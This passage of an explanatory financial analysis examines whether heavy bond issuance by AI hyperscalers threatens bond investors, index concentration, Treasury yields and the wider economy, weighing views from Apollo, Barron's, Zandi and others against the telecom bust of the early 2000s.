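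But Apollo seems to have changed the index as well as the forecast. The companies sold about $80 billion of dollar bonds between September and November 2025. In a $9 trillion index, that would have raised their share from 2.7% in July to about 3.6% in December, but the outlook put it at 3.0% that month. Slok's percentages are much closer to bfinance's for the Bloomberg index, which is worth only $7.5 trillion. Starting from that smaller index, Apollo's original assumptions would give a share of about 8.4% in 2030, so the different index may explain nearly half of the revision.

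The same correction applies to individual companies. In a $9 trillion index, Amazon would have had a weight of about 1.2% in August 2026 and Oracle about 1.1%. Their weights in the Bloomberg index were 1.4% and 1.3%, which makes Oracle appear to have passed its forecast weight for 2030 already. The correction also lowers bfinance's 4.85% for all five companies to roughly 4%, about where Apollo's original assumptions put them at the end of 2026. The January forecast therefore looks fairly accurate so far, and the apparent acceleration may be due in large part to the choice of index. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* projects a rise from just under 3% of the index before the data center boom to more than 7%, which is close to Apollo's first figure.

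AI's share is much higher in some parts of the market. AI-linked companies, including Nvidia, made up 34.6% of the Bloomberg index of AA-rated corporate bonds in late 2026, up from 0.6% in 2020, according to a MetLife Investment Management estimate cited by Hedgeweek. Many pension funds use the yields of highly rated bonds to calculate what their future pensions would cost today, and a lower yield raises that cost. If a rating agency downgraded a large technology company, its relatively high-yielding bonds would leave the AA index and the average yield could fall. A pension fund that owned the bonds would then lose money on them while its obligations grew. AI companies also sold nearly 40% of new long-dated investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG* (Slok, 2026). Apollo's worry about concentration is most convincing for investors who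 buy mainly long or highly rated bonds, as pension funds and life insurers do.

### Can highly rated bonds make lower-rated ones cheaper?

Apollo's analysts also think that hyperscaler bonds could lower the prices of bonds from companies unrelated to AI. At the end of December 2025, Meta's 30-year bonds had a spread of 103 basis points, while BBB bonds averaged about 100. An investor could earn slightly more by lending to Meta, despite its AA rating, than to a typical BBB company. Some investors would probably then sell BBB bonds and buy Meta's until BBB spreads widened enough to reward the extra risk. Cortese and colleagues warn that this could "reprice the entire market wider".

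A change of this kind would cause far larger losses than the hyperscalers' weight in the Bloomberg index suggests. Holders of the index would lose about $3 billion if spreads widened by 10 basis points on the five companies' bonds alone, but about $48 billion if spreads widened by that much on every bond in it.

But Apollo's evidence for the process was thin. It compared 30-year bonds with an index that includes bonds of all maturities, and investors usually want a wider spread on a longer bond from the same borrower. Some of Meta's spread of 103 basis points therefore compensated investors for lending for 30 years. Meta was also the only one of the four companies on Apollo's chart that fitted the argument in December 2025. The other three had spreads below the index average of 76 basis points, at 68 for Amazon and Alphabet and 52 for Microsoft.

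Meta's bonds still looked cheap in July 2026. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) reports that its longer bonds traded in line with those of many BBB companies, and attributes this to Meta's high capex, its narrower range of businesses and doubts about how it will make money from AI. This explanation suggests that, at least in Meta's case, investors see more risk than the rating implies. If so, the bonds aren't a bargain, and there is no reason for BBB spreads to move. Apollo's argument would be stronger if Meta had to pay more because it was selling more bonds than investors have room for. Its bonds would then be a bargain for the risk, and BBB companies would have to compete with them.

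### What Apollo sells

Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument. Credit is its largest asset management business, and much of that is private credit, meaning loans and other debt that investment firms arrange directly with borrowers instead of buying in the public bond market. Cortese and colleagues recommend private credit in Europe and loans to sports teams and leagues as ways to avoid the AI exposure in public bonds, and Apollo offers both. *Credit Opportunities in 2026* carries Apollo's standard notice that the firm may hold positions inconsistent with its published views.

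This is a reason to be cautious about the proposed remedy, private lending, but not to reject the forecast, because the assumptions are public and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Slok estimated in August 2026 that AI companies could support more than $2 trillion of additional investment-grade debt, but that the public market might absorb less than $1 trillion of it by 2030. Credit ratings and investors' reluctance to hold too much debt from one borrower would limit the amount. Slok expects the other $1 trillion or more to go to private lenders and calls this "a significant opportunity". In its midyear outlook, Apollo (2026) describes private investment-grade credit as "essential" to paying for data centers.

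An investor who follows that advice to finance data centers is still betting on AI. The private debt would pay for the same buildings and chips and depend on the same few tenants, as in the vehicle that financed Meta's Louisiana data center. Its advantages over an ordinary bond may include collateral and a higher yield, but it would add to the exposure that Apollo warns about. Four days after describing the $1 trillion opportunity, Slok recommended European private credit and sports financing to investors who wanted less exposure to AI. Those loans could provide some diversification. However, private loans in general seem steadier than bonds partly because they rarely trade, so their reported values change slowly even when the borrower's prospects change quickly.

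Apollo's claim that the public market can absorb only $1 trillion is the part of its case that most directly favors its own business, and the hardest to check. Another $1 trillion of bonds would give the five companies about 11% of a $9 trillion index by 2030, more than the six large banks had in 2025. Many funds would be reluctant to hold that much at 2025 spreads but might well buy it at wider ones, in which case the limit depends on how much the hyperscalers are willing to pay.

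## The view that bond investors should stay away: the Barron's argument

Apollo advised investors to spread their money more widely within credit. Barron's was blunter, advising readers to avoid the hyperscalers' bonds and "stick to the stock market" if they were enthusiastic about AI. Vanjani thought the companies were unlikely to default. But Barron's argued that they would borrow heavily for years, which could push down the price of their existing bonds, and that bondholders would get nothing extra if AI succeeded.

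### Limited gains

The five companies' shares rose by an average of 23% in 2025, compared with 16% for the S&P 500. Their bondholders received the same coupons they would have in a mediocre year, and could still have lost everything in a default. Ryan Jungk, who manages investment-grade bonds at Newfleet Asset Management, told Vanjani that bond investors expect to get their money back and don't necessarily want more risk and more reward from their safest borrowers.

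The bonds are still safer than the shares, but they don't offer a large possible gain to offset the possible loss. This is true of price changes as well as defaults. Meta's ten-year bonds yielded 0.75 percentage points more than Treasury bonds in January 2026. If that spread had shrunk to zero, a bond with a duration of 8 would have gained about 6%. Microsoft's spread was only 0.05 points, so its bondholders could gain at most about 0.4% from a narrower spread. For both companies' bonds, the possible loss from a wider spread has no comparable limit.

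In a podcast from Goldman Sachs (2026), Amanda Lynam, the bank's head of credit strategy research, said that creditors pay more attention than shareholders to how much they have invested in one company, because creditors don't share in the upside. But Zach Ablon, who runs the bank's credit sales desk, said creditors could benefit if the hyperscalers slowed their capital spending. The companies would need to sell fewer bonds, and the spreads on their debt could narrow while shares in their suppliers fell. A hyperscaler bond is therefore a somewhat different bet from an AI stock.

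### How new bonds hurt the owners of old ones

Suppose Alphabet has a ten-year bond outstanding that yields 4.7%, and has to offer 4.8% on a new one to attract enough buyers. The old bond's price then falls until it also yields about 4.8%. If the old bond has a duration of 8, its owner loses 0.8%, although Alphabet is as likely to repay as before. If this happens several times a year, the losses add up, and investors who expect this have a reason to wait before buying.

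John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, doubted that higher interest costs would slow Big Tech's borrowing the way they normally slow a borrower. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, he said that a company expecting AI investments to return 30% or more may not care about another half or full percentage point of interest. Even if the bonds are a good deal now, he said, "they're going to be a better deal down the road."

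Nate Liddle, an analyst at Columbia Threadneedle Investments, estimated for Vanjani that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would add $852 billion of bonds if they raised their debt to a full year's EBITDA by 2030, which would still be a low level. The technology sector, counting Amazon and Meta, would grow from 10.5% of investment-grade debt to about 22%, almost as much as banking's 23%. Liddle thought the companies could carry this much debt but the market would struggle to absorb it.

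The 22% figure looks a little high. Adding $852 billion to a $7.5 trillion index would raise technology's share from 10.5% to just under 20% if nothing else changed, and to about 18% if the rest of the market grew by 5% a year, as Apollo assumed. Reaching 22% would take a smaller market or more borrowing by other technology companies. Even a rise to 18% would be a very large change for four borrowers to cause.

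Lynam reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 by a different method. She estimated that the hyperscalers could add about $2 trillion of debt and remain investment grade. But the three largest borrowers in the index, all US banks, each had at most $175 billion of bonds in it. If each hyperscaler stopped at the banks' level, together they could add about $510 billion, much less than Liddle's $852 billion. This limit is customary, because investment-grade indexes don't cap a borrower's share. Goldman Sachs expected private lenders and foreign bond markets to provide much of the rest.

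Liddle did not think that investors should shun AI debt altogether, either. In *Bond investors join the AI infrastructure boom*, Liddle, Lu and colleagues warned about concentration and unproven returns, but also wrote that the building boom offered bond investors "compelling opportunities". A limit on how much debt the market can absorb at one price is a reason to demand a higher yield, but not a reason to stay away unless the yield on offer is too low.

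### What a wider spread would cost

Vanjani reported that spreads on some hyperscaler bonds had risen by as much as 0.6 percentage points since mid-September, while spreads on high-grade bonds in general had risen by less than 0.05 points. The table below is for an investor who bought at the January yields, when a ten-year Treasury note yielded 4.17%, and then saw spreads rise by another 0.6 points and stay there. A bond with a duration of 8 would lose about 4.8% of its value (8 × 0.6).

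| Borrower | Ten-year yield | Extra yield over Treasury, in points | Years of extra yield lost | Years until the investor is ahead of a Treasury holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.22% | 0.05 | 96 | about 9 |
| Amazon and Alphabet | 4.69% | 0.52 | 9.2 | about 5 |
| Meta | 4.92% | 0.75 | 6.4 | about 4 |
| Oracle | 5.78% | 1.61 | 3.0 | about 2 |

The loss on the Meta bond equals more than six years of extra yield, but the investor needs only about four years to catch up with someone who bought a Treasury bond, because a bond's duration shrinks as it approaches maturity. After four years, the Meta bond has six years left and a duration of about 5. The wider spread then lowers its price by about 3%, about as much as the investor has collected in extra yield.

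A rise of 0.6 points is a severe test for Meta. It was the largest among the hyperscalers and was probably Oracle's, since Meta's spread had widened by only 0.15 points by mid-November. If Meta's spread widened by another 0.15 points, a holder of the ten-year bond would lose 1.2%, or about 19 months of extra yield.

An investor who holds the bond to maturity avoids the 4.8% loss, provided Meta pays. The price of a bond bought for $1,000 would fall to about $952 but climb back towards $1,000 as maturity approached, and the investor would earn the 4.92% offered at purchase.

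By not waiting, the investor missed the chance to buy a Meta bond yielding 5.52% and earn $6 more a year on each $1,000. Ten years of that extra income is worth about $45 today, close to the fall in price. A life insurer can accept that loss, but a mutual fund may have to sell at a loss if its investors withdraw their money.

The argument is about price, so it is most convincing for Microsoft, the safest company of the five. Microsoft's bonds were scarce in January, and buyers received almost no compensation for the risk that the bonds would become less scarce.

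### Do fast-growing sectors end badly?

Vanjani cites the histories of telecom companies around 2000, home builders in the mid-2000s and shale energy after 2014. In each case investors lent heavily to a fashionable industry that then had trouble repaying. Robert Cohen, who runs developed-market credit at the bond manager DoubleLine, told Vanjani that excessive risks can build up when a sector "goes from very small to very large". Cohen had already told Reuters that AI was "clearly unproven", though not an imminent risk to the bond market.

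These precedents fit the rest of the argument poorly because they ended in defaults, while Vanjani mainly worried about falling bond prices at companies that would not default. They are relevant only if the hyperscalers could become much weaker than Vanjani expected.

The telecom bust is the best evidence that this can happen, because some of the companies that failed had good credit ratings. US telecom companies issued more than $500 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001, according to Quartz (2026). They were building for internet traffic that was said to double every 100 days but actually doubled about once a year. Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, counted $96.9 billion of defaults in 2002, more than half of it by communications companies. Holders of those companies' bonds recovered about 16 cents on the dollar on average. No sector had made up so large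 a share of a year's defaults in more than thirty years, according to Moody's figures in CFO (2003).

In 2002, 39% of the bond issues that defaulted had been investment grade when sold. The largest case was WorldCom, a long-distance and internet carrier. In May 2001 it sold $11.9 billion of bonds, a record for a US company, to strong demand (Gregson, *Verizon, WorldCom raise debt*, 2001). In early 2002 it was the country's tenth-largest corporate borrower and still had ratings of A3 from Moody's and BBB+ from S&P (Reuters, *S&P May Cut WorldCom Debt Rating*, 2002). Its rating fell to junk that May, and it defaulted within two months. Most of its bondholders eventually got 35.7 cents on the dollar in new bonds and shares (*MCI emerges from Chapter 11*).

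WorldCom's history weakens two reassurances about hyperscaler debt, investor demand and credit ratings. Demand for WorldCom's record bond sale was a poor guide to its safety, and the company kept a respectable rating until a few months before it defaulted. Morningstar's finding that large borrowers rarely fall to junk also depends partly on its 2002 starting date, since an earlier start would probably have included WorldCom.

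WorldCom had also fraudulently overstated its earnings by $11 billion. Without WorldCom, telecoms' share of the 2002 defaults falls to 31%, which is still very high for one industry. Altman and Bana found that the company looked "distinctly non-investment grade" long before the agencies downgraded it. If so, careful analysts could have avoided its bonds, which favors choosing among borrowers over avoiding a whole sector.

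### Are the hyperscalers like telecoms in 1998?

In December 2025, Bank of America analysts wrote that the hyperscalers looked "eerily similar to early-stage Telcos of '98", according to Wirz (2025) in *Bond Markets Flash Warning About AI Bubble Risk*. They had also found that telecom bonds sold off months before telecom stocks did. A week later, the bank said that the five companies generated more than enough cash, relative to their debt, to borrow more, according to Ma (2025) in *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’*. The two notes are compatible, because companies at the start of a borrowing boom usually have room to borrow.

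The hyperscalers differ from the telecoms mainly in their finances. According to Quartz, companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing had debts far larger than their cash flow, and many telecoms never made a profit. Four of the five hyperscalers have very high credit ratings and little debt relative to their earnings. PIMCO (2026), one of the largest bond managers, calls the telecom parallel "useful, but incomplete". It projects that the hyperscalers' capex will grow faster relative to their starting assets than the telecoms' did, but will take up a smaller share of their operating cash flow. The hyperscalers' share of the bond market has also grown less so far. By August 2026, Bank of America's own research institute was stressing the hyperscalers' stronger cash flow and balance sheets in *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026).

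Healthy profits didn't protect telecom companies in the 1990s, though. Their profits and margins grew steadily for much of 1996 to 2000, until demand weakened and many began losing money, according to *Telecommunications, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*, a review by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer. The source of the profits is a more durable difference between the two periods. WorldCom had to repay its debts from the same business it had overbuilt, whereas Alphabet and Amazon could repay theirs from their older businesses even if much of their new computing capacity stood idle. Oracle has less income from older businesses to fall back on.

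Shale energy and home building are weaker parallels. Shale producers borrowed mostly in the junk market, and few had another business to rely on when oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. Builders were similarly dependent on house prices, and most of the credit losses in the housing bust came from mortgages, not builders' bonds. Still, both cases illustrate how a borrowing boom can hurt borrowers by creating too much of what they sell. Extra drilling helped push down the price of oil, and too many data centers could do the same to the price of computing power.

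Vanjani also chose only sectors that ended badly. After the 2008–09 financial crisis, large banks sold so many bonds to rebuild their capital that financial companies became the largest sector of the investment-grade index. The heavy supply put upward pressure on spreads and let careful investors buy sound banks' bonds cheaply, according to T. Rowe Price research described by ETFdb. No wave of defaults by large US banks followed. This case fits Vanjani's reasoning better than the three in the article, because supply alone hurt prices, but it also shows that investors can stay away too long. By January 2026, bank bonds were among Wall Street's favorites, and Jungk liked them partly because banks would probably sell fewer bonds.

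### Why some managers bought anyway

Janet Rilling, a senior portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, expected some of the AI spending to fail but bought the bonds of companies she thought would succeed. "It's our job to select the winners," she told Vanjani. She had bought five-year and 10-year Oracle bonds in September and, more recently, 10-year and 30-year Meta bonds.

The yields partly support this view. If Meta's bondholders recovered as little in a default as WorldCom's did, an extra 0.75 points a year would cover a default risk of about 1.2% a year, or roughly 11% over ten years. Few analysts would put Meta's risk near that. The rest of the extra yield pays investors for price swings and further bond issuance, and an investor who can hold for ten years may be glad to take it.

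Oracle shows how hard it is to pick the right bonds. According to Wirz, the spread on its bond due in 2055 rose from about 1.2 percentage points in September to 2.11 in December. If Treasury yields didn't change, that implies a loss of 11% or 12% in under three months.

Managers also have a professional reason to buy. Many are trying to beat an index that contains a lot of government debt, and they can do that easily by buying highly rated corporate bonds that yield half a point more. Ed Al-Hussainy, a portfolio manager at Columbia Threadneedle, called the extra spread "so fantastic" for managers who have to buy investment-grade bonds. A fund that moved 5% of its money from Treasuries into Meta's bonds would earn about 0.04 percentage points more a year. That gain is tiny but steady, and the loss from a wider spread may never come, or may come after another manager has taken over.

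A fund measured against a corporate bond index is making a bet if it leaves out the hyperscalers, but in January that bet was small. The five companies made up about 3% of the index, so a fund that owned none of their bonds would have beaten the index by only about 0.14 percentage points if those bonds had all lost 4.8%. The same fund would lose more than 6% if Treasury yields rose by one percentage point. So the Barron's advice matters much more to people who buy individual bonds, or funds of long-dated ones, than to owners of a broad bond fund.

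Al-Hussainy preferred mortgage-backed securities from Ginnie Mae, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are bundles of home loans with payments guaranteed by a government agency or a government-backed company. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026) makes the same suggestion because corporate spreads are too narrow to compensate investors for the risk. These securities avoid the AI supply problem, but homeowners tend to repay early when interest rates fall, and investors then have to reinvest at lower yields.

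Investors who also own shares have a further reason to avoid Big Tech's bonds. Baynes (2026), a strategist at Vanguard, points out that people hold bonds largely to offset losses on stocks, and that a disappointment in AI could hurt both at once. Baynes considers the compensation for this concentration thin, but adds that "nothing here is a solvency warning". Moving from Meta's bonds into its shares, as the last line of the Barron's article suggests, would increase an investor's exposure to AI. Treasuries or agency mortgage securities would be a closer substitute for the safe part of a portfolio.

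### Snowden's case for avoiding the bonds

The fullest restatement of the argument came later in 2026 from Snowden, the head of fixed income at the fund manager Artemis. In *Artemis's Snowden*, Snowden replied to a client who thought that spreads on Alphabet's and Microsoft's bonds were too wide for such good companies. Snowden agreed that the companies were good but not that the spreads were too wide. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI, some of which they would borrow, and Snowden expected AI bonds as a group to do worse than the rest of the market.

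If spreads narrowed instead, Snowden thought, the companies might sell their planned bonds sooner, which would limit any gain. This seems to conflict with Queen's view that the companies hardly care what they pay. They can both be partly right if interest costs affect when the companies borrow but have little effect on how much. In that case, early buyers would gain little if spreads narrowed and would have no protection if they widened.

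Snowden went further than Vanjani on credit quality, saying the companies might lose their AA ratings after a few more years of capex, bond sales and lease commitments, many of which don't yet appear on their balance sheets. Snowden also saw "hints" of the complexity of Enron, the energy trader that hid its debts before collapsing in 2001. That comparison seems strained, because these companies disclose their lease commitments.

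Snowden also argues that the best borrower in a lagging sector must lag, but this is true only if supply from weaker borrowers keeps pushing down the price of the stronger ones' bonds. Otherwise, the strongest borrower can beat the market while the sector trails it on average, particularly if investors have sold all the companies' bonds together.

Snowden also cited a Barclays survey in which only 23% of US credit managers were significantly underweight the hyperscalers. He suspected that the average manager had bought too early and had little room left to buy more, though the survey result doesn't establish that. In Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), Loren Moran of Wellington Management said investors still had cash but increasingly preferred to put it elsewhere. A lack of room and a preference for other investments have similar effects on prices for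 now, but investors who have cash can change their minds.

Snowden's own purchases suggest the objection is mostly to the terms of the lending. Artemis bought a bond from the data center company Equinix, secured on two existing buildings in Slough, west of London. Amazon rents about 40% of the space, and Microsoft probably rents another 40%. Repayment still depends heavily on two hyperscalers, but the bond matures in 2031, the debt is only 55% of the buildings' value, and the spread is wider than on unsecured bonds from similar companies.

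Other managers tried to avoid the supply by lending to weaker companies. In March 2026 Janus Henderson argued that the hyperscalers' borrowing had affected the high-yield market less. But by August, AI accounted for about 18% of the year's new bonds in both the investment-grade and high-yield markets, according to Goldman Sachs.

Some investors are staying away only temporarily. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, writes that Invesco, where he heads North American investment-grade credit, is holding money back because he expects AI bonds to get cheaper, and that their yields could become a "generational opportunity". If many funds do the same, their eventual buying will limit how far spreads can widen. Waiting also costs money. An investor who bought Treasuries instead of Meta's ten-year bonds in January 2026 gives up income equal to about 1.5% of the investment over two years,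 so Meta's spread has to widen by about 0.23 percentage points in that time for the delay to pay off.

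## The view that the borrowing endangers the wider economy

Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics thinks the borrowing could hurt even people who don't own the bonds. In December 2025 he called it a "mounting potential threat to the financial system and broader economy", according to Paoli's *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat'* (2025). In the Washington Post article that the Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the AI boom the first bubble to combine real estate, technology and government policy.

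Some people who think the borrowing endangers the wider economy argue that companies are borrowing heavily for a technology whose profits are uncertain, and that pension funds, insurers and other lenders end up holding the debt. If AI disappoints, many of these lenders would lose money at once. They would then lend less, and investment would fall across the economy. Torsten Slok of Apollo argues separately that interest rates would rise for everyone even if AI succeeds and no company defaults.

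### Is the borrowing larger than before the dot-com crash?

Zandi's best-known evidence is that technology companies are borrowing more than they did before the dot-com crash of 2000. *Moody’s senior economist flags AI companies ‘mounting threat’ to the economy* (2025) reports that the measure was bonds sold by technology companies, excluding those that only refinanced older debt. The 2025 total was a record before adjusting for inflation. After the adjustment, it was still above the level of the late 1990s but only near the peaks of the low-rate years.

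Zandi does not seem to have adjusted for the companies' size, and a company with ten times the profit can carry ten times the debt. The hyperscalers' liabilities equaled 48% of their assets in the third quarter of 2025, compared with just under 80% for S&P 500 companies, according to CreditSights figures reported by Quartz.

The comparison with the 1990s also depends on the industry chosen. Zandi pointed out that the internet companies of that decade had little debt because they raised their money from shareholders and venture capitalists. The heavy borrowers were telecom companies, whose US bond sales from 1996 to 2001 averaged at least $83 billion a year, or about $160 billion in 2025 dollars, though some of that may have been refinancing. Zandi expected the ten largest AI companies to issue a little over $120 billion in 2025. Relative to the US economy, the telecom companies borrowed about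 twice as much, at roughly 0.9% of GDP a year compared with 0.4%.

AI borrowing in 2025 was therefore large compared with that of the dot-com companies, but not with that of the telecoms, whose defaults caused most of bondholders' losses. The comparison became more worrying in 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October. That is about 2% of GDP, although it covers many more companies than Zandi's ten.

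### From disappointing profits to unpaid debts

"If these companies are so profitable, why are they using debt?" Kedrosky asked in the Post. In January, the easy answer was that debt is cheaper than equity. By November, a less comfortable answer was that capex was using up nearly all the cash from their businesses. *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026), an essay by an economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, reports that the five biggest AI spenders had used 95% of that cash on capex over the previous four quarters, up from about half in 2024.

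OpenAI's contract with Oracle shows how weak AI profits could lead to unpaid debts. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over five years starting in 2027, or about $60 billion a year. According to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still have the data centers and the debt but would be without its main customer.

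But Alphabet could still repay its lenders from advertising, and Zandi agrees that debt alone won't bring down the AI companies. This step of the argument is convincing for Oracle and for smaller companies like CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips that it rents out. It is much weaker for the other four hyperscalers.

### Who would take the losses?

The Federal Reserve examined data center financing closely for the first time in November 2026. It found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt, Lichtenberg reported. The largest US banks had nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, private lenders, utilities and special purpose vehicles. That total overstates the danger because it includes lending to electric utilities and to some of the strongest companies in the world.

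A lender can absorb larger losses when more of its own money is behind its loans. An investor with $30 of assets for every $1 of its own money loses everything if the assets fall by a little over 3%. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were in roughly that position in 2008, and they had to renew much of their funding every day. Business development companies, the funds that make many private loans, have about $1 of debt for every $1 of their own money, according to Furman. Their assets would have to lose half their value to wipe them out. The law lets them borrow up to $2 for every $1 of their own, and at that limit a loss of a third would wipe them out.

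Slok told Patterson and Mallaby that life insurers are also safer holders than the investment banks were, because the insurers' long-term annuities leave little risk of a run. Slok's firm arranges such loans, but Furman reaches the same conclusion. Banks are more of a concern because their leverage is around 10, by Slok's estimate, and they also lend to the private lenders, so some losses could reach them indirectly.

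### Why the losses could come together

Guy LeBas, a bond strategist at Janney Capital Management, described a hypothetical case in *More Big Tech company debt 'would increase the macro risks'* (Edwards, 2025). A startup borrows against its chips and rents space in a data center whose owner has borrowed from the same lender. If demand for AI falls, the startup stops paying, the chips lose value and the owner loses a tenant. The lender then has two bad loans and poor collateral.

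Investors who can't see these connections may sell everything that looks similar. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gave this reason when he warned in November 2026 that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs." Mallaby added that investors who need cash sell whatever is easiest to sell, including assets unrelated to AI.

Furman finds it reassuring that lenders are already so worried. In 2006 many people thought houses were overpriced, but investors still trusted AAA-rated mortgage securities and accepted them as collateral for overnight loans. The crisis came when those securities turned out to be unsafe. Lenders to the weakest AI companies, by contrast, are charging higher interest to cover the risk, and CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15% in November 2026. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 market participants, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system,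 up from 50% in May.

Investors' worry is only limited protection, though. Patterson pointed out that fund managers who sell too early can lose their jobs if the boom continues, so many stay invested despite their doubts. A high yield compensates them for expected losses but doesn't prevent them from all selling in the same week. Low leverage and long-term funding are better reasons for calm. Furman thinks the risks are fairly small but growing.

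### Would investment fall?

Investment could fall sharply even if every bondholder got paid. Slok estimated in August 2026 that data center construction made up about 1% of US GDP and would peak at around 3%. In the dot-com era, spending on fiber-optic cables rose only from about 0.5% to 1.2% of GDP over several years, and a modest recession still followed in 2001. Slok worries mainly that a boom that grows this quickly could also reverse quickly.

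A fall in share prices might be enough to start the reversal. Ryan Hammond, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, thought managers might reconsider how fast to expand if investors reacted badly to surprise increases in capex. Shareholders would also feel poorer and spend less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute considers a loss of $10 trillion in wealth, which, relative to the size of the economy, is about half the loss of 2006–2009. He uses the standard estimate that people cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, which gives a cut of $200 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP. Losing a dollar of housing wealth reduces spending at least twice as much, which is one reason the housing bust did so much more harm.

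A downturn like the one in 2001 therefore seems more plausible than another 2008. Debt would make such a downturn worse, because companies still owe interest when revenue falls, and lenders who have taken losses are slower to finance anyone else. Hammond's team wrote in November 2025 that leverage was still small but that a continued shift towards debt "would increase the macro risks", and the shift did continue. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, but thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

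### Slok's argument about interest rates

*U.S. debt is competing with a record supply of corporate bonds* (Ma, 2026) reports that Slok asked in January 2026 who would buy all the new hyperscaler bonds. If the buyers would otherwise have bought Treasury bonds, the government has to offer higher yields to attract other buyers. If they would otherwise have bought mortgage securities, mortgage rates rise relative to Treasury yields. Economists call this crowding out, though they usually worry that government borrowing will crowd out companies.

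According to Slok's figures in Apollo's *$14 Trillion in IG Supply Coming to the Market* (2026), the government has to refinance about $10 trillion of existing debt that year and borrow another $2 trillion to cover its deficit, and companies will sell about $2 trillion of bonds.

One objection is that refinancing adds no net supply, because the owner of a maturing Treasury or corporate bond gets cash back and can buy the new one. In late 2025, LeBas put net new corporate issuance at $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Mizuho's *Q3 2026 Debt Capital Markets* (2026) reports that bond issuance in 2026 was up 34% in total but 102% after subtracting repayments. The comparison below of the two ways of counting assumes that net corporate issuance doubles over the full year.

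| Source of supply | Slok's count | After subtracting refinancing |
|---|---|---|
| Maturing Treasury debt | $10 trillion | none |
| Federal deficit | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Corporate bonds | $2 trillion | $1.2–1.6 trillion |
| Total | $14 trillion | $3.2–3.6 trillion |

Excluding bonds that replace older debt, as the objection suggests, cuts Slok's $14 trillion total by about three-quarters but raises AI's share of it. Bank forecasts in early 2026 centered on about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds for the year. That is about 2% of Slok's total, but about 9% of the net supply if few of those bonds replace older debt.

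Refinancing also determines how quickly higher rates raise the government's interest costs. An increase of 0.1 percentage points on $12 trillion of borrowing would cost the government $12 billion a year. The actual cost would be lower, because much of that debt is short-term bills, whose yields depend more on Federal Reserve policy than on the supply of long bonds. The same increase would add about $26 a month to the payment on a new 30-year, $400,000 mortgage.

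*How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, weights the supply of bonds by duration instead of counting dollars. By this measure, AI bonds would add about an eighth as much in 2026 as new Treasury debt. The paper also identifies two less visible effects. Private loans usually have floating rates, which data center owners convert to fixed rates using swaps, contracts to exchange one kind of interest payment for another. This adds to the long-term risk that other investors must hold. Banks swap the fixed rates on the bonds they sell for floating rates, so if hyperscaler bonds displace bank bonds, that risk rises even if total issuance doesn't.

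### Did AI bonds raise Treasury yields in 2026?

The evidence from March was mixed. Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds on the busiest day on record for investment-grade bond sales. Deutsche Bank analysts thought the day's sales put some upward pressure on the ten-year Treasury yield, which rose by as much as 0.06 percentage points. But an auction of 30-year Treasury bonds later that week drew solid demand.

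By August, ten-year and 30-year Treasury yields were at twenty-year highs. The Treasury announced that it would at least double its purchases of its own long-dated bonds, from $2 billion to $4 billion per operation, according to CFR. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much of the companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", meaning that they hardly cared what they paid. John Queen of Capital Group held a similar view. Ma (2026) reported in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* that the market strategist Ed Yardeni agreed that AI was crowding out the government. Yardeni reasoned that because spreads had barely widened despite the heavy supply of bonds, Treasury yields must have risen instead.

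MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) disputes part of this. Spreads on many hyperscaler bonds had widened since the autumn of 2025, making the bonds less like Treasuries, so the two compete less directly. The effects that Slok and Barron's describe therefore partly offset each other, because the more hyperscalers pay in wider spreads, the less Treasury yields have to adjust.

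Deficits, inflation, a strong economy and the effect of the Iran war on oil prices also pushed yields up in 2026. Patterson and Mallaby think AI debt contributed slightly but federal deficits mattered more, and the Dallas estimate of an eighth supports them. Mallaby also thinks Bessent had the problem backwards, because government borrowing was making AI more expensive to build. The government and tech companies compete for the same savings, so which one to blame depends largely on whose spending seems more worthwhile.

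Crowding out is costly but would not normally cause a crisis. It could do so through hedge funds, which hold almost 10% of Treasuries in the basis trade, according to Slok. They buy the bonds with borrowed money and sell futures contracts on them to profit from small price differences. A sharp move in yields could force them to sell quickly. The problem Slok describes would get worse if the boom continued. A collapse in AI spending would worsen the problem Zandi describes, but it would also relieve the pressure on interest rates because the companies would sell fewer bonds. Lower rates would then soften the bust somewhat.

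### Who would pay if the government guaranteed the debt?

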